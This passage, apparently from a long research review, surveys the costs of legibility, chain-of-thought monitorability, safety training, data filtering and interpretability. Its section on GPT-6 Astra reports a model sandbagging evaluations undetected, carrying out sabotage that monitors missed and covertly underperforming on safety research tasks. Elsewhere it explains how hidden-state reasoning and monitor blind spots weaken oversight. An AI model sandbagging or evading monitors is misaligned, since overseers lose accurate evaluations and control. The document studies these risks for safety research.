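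The helpful prover, which was trained to write checkable solutions, remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model, so the helpful prover made twice as many mistakes.

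How well the method works also depends on the verifier's size. It worked about equally well with verifiers that had between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover gave high accuracy but poor legibility. Kirchner and colleagues say better settings might have helped in both cases. More fundamentally, the rewards require known answers, so developers can't use this version of the method on problems nobody has solved.

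### Leaving the solver alone

Kim and Lee argue that the tax arises because one model has to both find the answer and make it easy to check, so they split the job between two models. They train a solver only to be correct and then leave it unchanged. They then train a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier can check.

The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. A faithful translation of a wrong answer earns no positive reward, so training doesn't encourage the translator to defend the solver's mistakes.

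Kim and Lee tested this on 1,024 grade-school maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The difference between the solver's accuracy with and without the translator is a single problem. In this experiment, then, the legibility tax practically disappeared.

It is less clear that the translations were easier to check. Kim and Lee had no human checkers and only read samples, which generally became shorter and better structured. Their comparison also probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prover in their version of the ordinary game lost 35 points of accuracy, compared with 20 in the original experiment. They note that this prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the loss. The solver was also a weak model, Llama-2-7b from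 2023.

Using the translator reduces the loss of accuracy but takes more computation, because a second model has to rewrite every solution. The translator is "faithful" only in the sense that it keeps the final answer. Its proof may have nothing to do with how the solver reached that answer, which is Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another. That hardly matters for a maths problem if the proof is sound. But if an AI agent deletes files from a company's server, the operators need to know what led to the action, and they may not learn that from a well-written justification produced afterwards.

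### Smaller models that reason for longer

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor, usually another model, can predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour. In some of its 13 evaluations, researchers plant a hint and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the model's answer. In others, the monitor has to determine which method the model used to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task.

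The main score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no harmless cases.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. To test the effect of size, OpenAI trained a series of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of up to about 100, gave them all the same reasoning tasks, and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the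 text.

Small models write out more of their reasoning, which is an advantage for control, but this takes more computation per answer. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, and a model with 10 billion needs 20,000. At two operations per parameter per token, the large model uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and the small one uses 4 × 10¹⁴, twice as many.

OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for a small loss of capability, because the large model could have used the same extra computation to reason for longer and give slightly better answers. The size of both effects is uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The capability tests covered maths, science and coding, where longer reasoning helps. Li's results suggest that a small model would struggle to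 make up for its size by reasoning longer about obscure facts, since reasoning can't supply facts the model never stored.

Operators can also use extra computation to make a model easier to monitor by asking it follow-up questions. After the model answers, the operator asks whether it used the hint or did anything suspicious, and the monitor reads the reasoning behind its reply. This improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. Reading the reply alone helped less, so the reasoning contained revealing information that the reply left out. An operator can limit the extra computation by asking these questions only in suspicious cases.

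### Better reasoning is not always easier to monitor

Monitorability may not improve automatically as models get better at reasoning. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between capability and monitorability when they trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on maths, code, science or instruction-following tasks. In the smaller model, the two rose together in maths but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. In the larger model, they moved in opposite directions in maths and together in code.

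Most of the improvement in monitorability came in the first 300 of 800 training steps. The choice of training tasks also made a large difference. Training the larger model only on science made it harder to monitor on code. Training on following instructions, such as keeping to a required format, helped most consistently. When the researchers added 600 steps of instruction training after general training, the larger model's best monitorability score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57. This suggests that developers can get some monitorability just by choosing different training tasks.

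Xiong and colleagues also found that letting models write longer responses during training improved their performance but may have limited the gains in monitorability. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, which concerns how long a model reasons after training. The analysis by Xiong and colleagues also raises a doubt about the monitorability score. Higher scores went with more predictable outputs and more attention to the prompt, but not with answers that depended more on the written reasoning. Many of the tests put a hint in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt may just mention the hint more often.

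Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good to a monitor can make that reasoning less truthful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training models instead to keep information about their eventual output in the chain of thought, without specifying which behaviour a monitor will look for. It reports that this substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it and helped monitors predict the safety-related behaviour of models that still had it.

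### What happens when developers shorten the reasoning

Some developers shorten a model's reasoning to save computation. Like compressing a model's weights, this can alter other behaviour while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Zeng, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after several kinds of shortening in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026). The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B as percentages. Lower is better only in the second column of figures.

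| Method | Safe response to harmful request | Completion of harmful tasks with tools | Accuracy across 29 languages | Recognises unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortening | 68.8 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| L1 (training to a set length) | 58.8 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 79.0 |
| Prompt to "be concise" | 63.0 | 52.0 | 69.0 | 73.4 |
| TokenSkip (leaving out tokens) | 65.3 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 75.0 |
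| Preference training | 65.0 | 55.4 | 65.6 | 75.0 |

L1 made the model better at languages and at recognising unanswerable questions, but it also led to about 40 more unsafe responses on the test of 400 harmful requests. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same method barely changed responses to harmful requests but reduced the share of unanswerable questions the model recognised from 51% to 35%.

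The last row shows Zeng and colleagues' own method, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers chosen for safety as well as length. It shortened reasoning by 19.3% on reasoning benchmarks. Qwen3-8B lost almost four points on harmful requests, but two other models improved, one from 71.5% to 82.2%. So shorter reasoning doesn't have to make a model less safe. However, these tests score a model's answers and don't measure whether a monitor could still learn what it needs from the shorter text.

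### Reasoning in hidden states

A developer can also move some of the reasoning out of the text. An ordinary transformer runs its layers once for each token it writes. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs a block of layers several times per token, feeding the block's output back in each time. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains that each pass continues the model's reasoning without writing anything down. Researchers sometimes call the numbers passed between loops "neuralese", because the model can process them but people can't read them.

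A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. If it runs a block of ten layers four times, it does about as much computation per token as a model with 40 ordinary layers, with a quarter of the parameters. It can therefore be small and still do much of its reasoning without writing it down. This weakens the link between small size and monitorability, because OpenAI attributed that link to the amount of computation behind each token.

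According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones while using 50 to 90% less computing power. If so, a developer who avoids loops would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. Kahn doesn't identify the studies, so this range is only a rough guide. The increase is far smaller than the factor of 100 to 1,000 for sparse weights, but it would still matter to a company that serves millions of users. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on a company's outputs, which gives the company another reason to use it.

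Developers can limit loops to part of a model, as OpenAI did in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had limited their use to keep the reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, letting a model think for longer before each written token seems to make it more capable, but may make its reasoning less transparent.

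Avoiding loops wouldn't preserve monitorability indefinitely. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), an OpenAI study, assesses monitorability indirectly by measuring how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning reveals. Models that predicted text better before reasoning training also solved more problems without written steps. Some architecture changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what their reasoning reveals. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

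These measures are only loosely linked to actual evasion. Inc. Russia's summary of the study reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that models had difficulty controlling their reasoning even when they knew that someone was monitoring it. Larger models had more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer.

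### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's monitors missed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed model card, which reports lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the drop isn't simply a result of Astra writing less. It could come from the loops, greater capability or other changes in training, and comparing two finished products can't separate these causes.

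OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, which is reassuring only to the extent that those monitors still work.

Later evidence gives some reason for doubt. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed such underperformance, OpenAI found no obvious decision to underperform in Astra's reasoning. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,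 was even better at evading monitoring in some tests.

Reading a model's reasoning can even make a monitor miss more violations. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. It had little chance to test this, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. Outside inspectors therefore need both access to a model's reasoning and the freedom to choose the monitor that reads it.

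## What does it cost to train norms into a model?

Developers train norms into models to prevent misbehaviour, whereas reading a model's reasoning helps people catch it once it has begun. Developers can leave text out of the training data so that the model never learns certain things, or add examples of good conduct to the text used in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token. They can also train the model afterwards on people's preferences or on written rules. In experiments on reasoning models, this later training has lowered accuracy by 1 to 31 points. Leaving out or adding text has usually lowered average scores by four points or less.

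Developers intend some of the capability loss from training norms into a model. For example, they may want it to be unable to explain how to make a virus more dangerous. Only unintended losses, such as getting worse at school biology, count as a capability cost of the norm.

### Training on preferences

Most developers add norms last. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the three steps that OpenAI used for ChatGPT:

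1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them, with the same loss as in pretraining.
2. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score.
3. The first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the first model's weights to raise the scores.

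For each pair in step 2, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r_w is the score of the answer people preferred, and r_l is the score of the other one. If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model assigns a 73% probability to the preferred answer, and the loss is 0.31.

Step 3 can damage abilities that the prompts don't exercise, such as translation. A variant called PPO-ptx therefore also trains on ordinary pretraining text. In simplified form, it maximises

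reward − β × (drift from the model of step 1) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text)

This is plain PPO when γ is zero. Developers can also replace some of the human comparisons by writing a list of rules and having a language model judge which answer follows them better.

### The alignment tax before reasoning models

Researchers call the capability lost through such training the alignment tax. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave an optimistic early estimate. They tried simple ways of making a model helpful, honest and harmless, such as prompting, and found that modest interventions "do not compromise the performance of large models". But prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so this result is weaker evidence about training, which does.

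OpenAI applied the three steps to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a PPO-ptx model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Training on preferences can therefore make a small model much more useful, but it can't supply the facts the model lacks. On the line Li fitted to factual questions, a size difference of this order corresponds to about 34 points of recall.

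Later work found clear losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Yong Lin and colleagues in which training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Of the remedies they tried, model merging, which combines the weights from before and after the training, worked best, but according to the survey a slight loss remained.

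### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models seem to lose more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length. They compared two training sets, each with 1,000 answers to harmful questions, and trained the model to imitate the answers by going through the set five times. The answers in DirectRefusal gave short, fixed reasoning and a refusal, while those in SafeChain contained long reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests of maths and science, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

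| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also left the model worse at maths and science than before it learned to reason. The training took ten minutes on eight GPUs. It may also have taught the model to cut its reasoning short, in which case much of the 31-point loss comes from badly designed examples rather than the norm. A comparison model trained on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would have distinguished the two explanations.

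SafeChain lowered the average score across three tests by seven points. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and the drop there amounts to three problems. The average drop on the other two tests was 5.6 points.

The results also varied between models. With SafeChain, a DeepSeek model lost one point on GPQA, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model lost so little because the SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model and resembled its reasoning. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

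Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including one that, during safety training, freezes the weights most important for reasoning. It also cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. This finding is hard to reconcile with the DirectRefusal result, unless the loss there came from repeating the same fixed reasoning rather than from its length.

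*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, so the tax can be zero. The 2025 survey had ruled that out by defining the tax as something that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *SAVeR²* first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty and trains with verifiable rewards. Huang and colleagues used only imitation, on a small set of examples. Their figures show how much reasoning performance a model can lose through careless safety training, but they are a poor guide to how much a large developer has to give up.

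### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, where a clever prompt or some retraining can bring it out. A developer can instead remove the relevant text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter works in three steps:

1. A language model reads about 24,000 documents on the subject and lists their key terms.
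2. A program searches every training document for these terms. Over 90% of documents contain too few of them and pass without further checks.
3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

For the main training run, they skipped the third step and removed every document the list had flagged, about 8% of the total, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute used for training.

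They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models showed no loss on general tests. A model could score 46% on their four-option test of the removed knowledge by always choosing the longest answer, so they added a version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

The knowledge was also hard to put back, even when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid it.

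Filtered models still answered questions on the removed subjects well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied such a passage.

Removing entire documents also removes the harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead label individual tokens and train the model to predict only the harmless ones. GPT-2 had picked up some French from a few French phrases inside English documents, which suggested to them that short passages matter. They tried to remove the model's knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, while preserving its knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged its knowledge of biology less than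 filtering documents did.

The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, needed about 7,000 times as much compute as one trained on unfiltered data to reach the same loss on medical text. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. Developers want this factor to be large, because it applies only to the subject they want to remove. The model scored around chance on two medical exams, and Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable drop in scores on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. Filtering became more effective as models grew, although even the largest was tiny by current standards.

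### Knowledge in removable parts

Filters make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* has a precision of 44% when it catches 98% of dangerous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. A looser filter would let dangerous text through. Their alternative keeps the text and controls where the model stores what it learns. They reserve some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject and treat the training text in three ways:

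- Text labelled as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved parts.
- For text labelled as harmless, the reserved parts are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Text without a clear label can change everything.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parts to zero. The method tolerates missing labels because, once the reserved parts have begun to specialise in a subject such as biology, the model also relies mainly on them to process unlabelled biology text. Training on that text therefore mostly changes the reserved parts.

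Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject. Learning everything else took 6% more compute. To bring biology back to the level of an ordinary model, they needed to retrain on 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for a model that had unlearned biology after training. Filtering the training data made biology about as hard to restore. A model trained with a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed 92 million tokens too, and one trained with a looser filter needed 85 million. The method's advantage over filtering is that it preserves more of the neighbouring subjects.

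*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) turns the reserved parts into separate modules, one for each sensitive subject. This is the joint research by AE Studio and Anthropic that the company's press release described. The developer can switch each module on for users with a legitimate need, such as virologists, and off for everyone else. One training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations, whereas filtering would require a separate model for each.

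They express results as a compute ratio, which is the share of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss as the modular model. On children's stories, with certain topics treated as "sensitive", the modular model's ratio on everything else was 0.94. This is a compute multiplier of about 1.06, close to what Shilov and colleagues found. With real text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, a modular model with 800 million parameters performed nearly as well on general text as an ordinary one.

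When only half the text had labels, the modular model had a ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, and a model trained on filtered text had 0.85. Both models still know something about those subjects, since an ordinary model has learned a great deal by 60% of the way through its training, although much of that is general language that no filter should remove. The gap between removed and retained subjects grew as Roland and colleagues scaled their models up to five billion parameters.

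The simulated attackers failed to restore the knowledge, but they retrained the model on only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that more retraining would restore part of the knowledge. They haven't tested whether the separation survives instruction training, and they acknowledge that a clean split may be impossible where dangerous and useful abilities overlap.

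Overlap matters most for norms such as honesty. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to behaviour instead of knowledge. Its models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, acquire an unwanted behaviour during later training, and a monitor flags some kinds of cases but misses others. Training steers what the model learns from flagged cases into an added component, which the researchers then remove. If this works reliably, a developer could remove an unwanted behaviour without removing the abilities it depends on.

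### Training only on permitted text

Developers can also choose training text based on what its owners allow. This norm applies to the developer's behavior, and any loss of general knowledge is a side effect.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text for *The Common Pile v0.1*. The collection includes research papers, court decisions, old books, computer code and transcripts of more than a million videos. It excludes text whose licence forbids commercial use or adaptation, and sources that might have put an open licence on work they didn't own. Two seven-billion-parameter models, trained on one and two trillion tokens of this text, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar compute budgets. Llama 1 and Llama 2 date from 2023, so the result doesn't show that open text could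 support a current flagship model.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that a smaller model trained on the same collection, with 1.8 billion parameters, outperformed other open models of its size. It still trailed the larger models trained on unlicensed text. *Apertus* (2025) extends the approach to open, compliant models for many languages.

A weaker rule is to respect opt-outs, which website owners declare in a file listing what automated programs should not copy. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to a large collection of educational web pages, which removed 8% of the tokens. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on each version. They also further trained a model that had already been trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of text that complied with the opt-outs, with and without the restricted medical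 text. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| What the test measures | With restricted text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and common sense, average of ten tests | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Choosing the real continuation of a New York Times article | 50.6 | 48.6 |
| Facts reported in the New York Times | 28.9 | 27.5 |
| Biomedical research questions | 63.0 | 61.4 |
| Public health and science claims | 46.9 | 44.5 |

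The general average hides small losses because the model that respected opt-outs gained more than five points on one of the ten tests. It was 0.3 points behind on the other nine together. Fan and colleagues also found that it was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting statements altered to mislead it.

The loss is clearest in medicine, probably because several large medical publishers had opted out. But it appeared only in the model trained for longer. After only 100 billion tokens of training, the restricted medical text made no consistent difference.

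The New York Times results include both intended and collateral losses. A publisher that opts out presumably wants models to stop reproducing its articles, so a model's reduced skill at continuing them is intended. Losing the facts in them is collateral, though a drop of 1.4 points on a test of 1,000 questions could easily be chance. When Fan and colleagues removed a further 1,158 news sites, the general average barely changed, and knowledge of political claims and recent changes didn't decline. Other websites repeat the same facts and sometimes the same articles, so the opt-outs are only partly effective. The share of documents that contained a long passage from the newspaper fell by only a quarter.

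### Examples of good conduct in pretraining

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to predict this text might learn to behave the same way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well (for one model) or badly (for the other). These documents included news articles, research papers and stories, and often explained why the AI system had rejected the alternative.

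The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The researchers had written documents to match only some of the situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Situations with matching documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
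| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would give 50%, so the ordinary model had little preference. Adding the good examples created a strong one, which carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. It also worked far better than removing the bad examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on text about such dilemmas hasn't learned what is at stake in them.

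All four models then went through the same later training, in which they first imitated examples and then learned from preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model pretrained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. So the effect of pretraining lasted, and later training alone did not match it. But most of the later training covered science, general conversation and following instructions, and its safety examples mainly concerned toxic or dangerous content rather than deception and power-seeking. A developer who added examples about those risks might close much of the gap.

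The average score across seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%, and some scores fell further. On PIQA, which tests whether a model can pick the workable one of two ways to do an everyday task, the score fell from 66% to 55%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The score on an easy science test fell from 85% to 74%. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, using about 20,000 GPU-hours per model, so chance may explain part of these differences.

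### Do early norms hold better than late ones?

Retraining a subject into a model takes many times longer if the model never learned it, or stored it in parts that the developer removed, than if the model learned it and then had it suppressed. Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't seem to make norms harder to train in later. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, although earlier studies had found that models trained on less toxic text were harder to teach to refuse toxic requests.

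The evidence is weaker for conduct. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025) in which further training made models drift back towards behaviour learned in pretraining, which favours teaching norms early. But in Tice and colleagues' own experiment, the timing hardly mattered. A model trained on the good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after later training, compared with 15.2% for a model given about a tenth as many examples, all in the last 1% of pretraining. The late version also lost less on the PIQA test, where it scored 63%, although its MMLU score fell from 53% to 47%.

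The content of the training data may therefore matter more than when the model sees it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* argues that reward can only teach a model to weigh penalties against gains. That argument doesn't apply directly here, because these models learned their norms by predicting text about good conduct, not from rewards. Still, choosing the better of two described actions is much easier than refraining from a profitable violation that nobody would notice, and the models were too weak for a realistic test of such restraint.

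Training a model on narrowly harmful material, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues found that examples of good conduct in pretraining didn't prevent this. Compression can also weaken a learned norm, as the tests on the answer "unknown" showed.

### Who chooses the norms?

Each of these methods requires someone to decide what counts as dangerous, permitted or good. Huang and colleagues' examples of harmful questions include a request for a Spanish swear word, which many people would see no harm in answering. In one of Tice and colleagues' situations, an AI system is designing its successor, and the "aligned" choice is to give the successor whatever goals are in the developers' official specification. Training of this kind teaches a model to defer to its developers, which protects the public only if the developers mean well. Tice and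 colleagues acknowledge that people with bad intentions could use the same technique, and they call the choice of values an open problem.

They reply that the problem applies equally to later training. Their results also support a stronger reply, that a developer can't avoid the choice by leaving the training text alone. Removing discussion of AI from the text changed the model's answers considerably, so the people who wrote that discussion had been shaping the model's conduct, though no one had chosen them to do so.

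This refutes the idea of a neutral model but leaves open who should decide. When a model is trained only on permitted text, the people affected have some say, because authors choose their licences and website owners can opt out. Removable modules let one model serve users with different needs, but the developer still decides who qualifies as a virologist. When a model is trained on examples of good conduct, the developer alone decides what counts as good, unless it publishes the examples. Tice and colleagues released their invented documents along with the models, so outsiders can read what the models learned to treat as good behaviour and object to it.

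## Does an interpretable model give people more control?

Norms protect people only if someone can tell when a model breaks them and do something about it. Experiments only partly support the idea that interpretable models help with both. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its outputs better than people who couldn't, but in three of four experiments they corrected its large mistakes less. Engineers can steer a language model towards a named concept by changing its internal numbers, but written instructions have so far worked about as well or better.

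### People and a model they could see

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. They registered their hypotheses before each one.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. One group had no model. Each of the other four groups had a linear model that used either two of the facts or all eight, and saw either the model's full formula or only its prediction. The predictions were the same in all four groups for every apartment but one, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

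After ten practice rounds, participants judged twelve more apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were meant to test whether participants would notice the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

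People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They also said they trusted the model slightly more than people with the eight-fact black box did, but they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments. Following it more closely would have helped, because people's adjustments made the predictions worse on average. On the three-bathroom apartment, where the model was badly wrong, people who saw a formula corrected it less than people who saw only the prediction. On the other trick apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the group without a model came closest to the true price.

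A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave similar weight to the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the large mistakes as well as the other participants did.

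Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd apartments, and that people in the third experiment had already noticed the oddities when they made their first estimates. They tested this on another 800 people by warning half of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Once again, unwarned people who saw the formula corrected the model less than those who didn't see it, but the warning nearly eliminated this difference.

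The participants were members of the public doing a short online task for at most $2.50. A loan officer who uses the same model every day might do better, but Bell and colleagues' later study of public-policy models gives no strong reason to expect this. People in that study understood black-box models about as well as interpretable ones.

However, the researchers had found the traps by reading the formula, where they could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The formula helped people who studied it in advance, even though it hindered people who had to judge one case after another. OpenAI's researchers were also studying a model in advance when they predicted from a circuit that it would miscount brackets. An interpretable model may therefore help the engineers who test it more than the staff who supervise its daily decisions.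 For those staff, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking for a person's own estimate first, and hiding the formula until someone wants to see it.

### Adding a concept's direction

Engineers can also use what they know about a model to change its behaviour directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, separate locating the parts responsible for a behaviour from steering, which means changing those parts to alter the output. A common method adds a concept's direction to the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token:

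h ← h + γ × e

Here h is the hidden state, e is the concept's direction scaled to length 1, and γ is the strength. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the numbers it receives, so anything an engineer adds at one layer reaches later layers.

In an ordinary model, engineers first have to estimate a concept's direction. They can average the hidden states from texts that contain the concept and subtract the average from texts that don't. Or they can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands, and then have a language model label the directions. Engineers can skip this step with Steerling-8B because its parameters already include a direction for each of its named concepts, and it uses these directions to make part of its predictions.

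The same strength affects some concepts more than others. Madsen and colleagues therefore calculate the strength by choosing a target for the largest change in any token's score and dividing it by the largest change that a strength of 1 would cause. If that change is 2, a target of 6 gives a strength of 3.

### Why subtraction promotes unrelated words

To suppress a concept, an engineer could subtract its direction instead. But a direction raises the scores of some words and lowers the scores of others, so subtracting it also raises the scores of the words it lowers.

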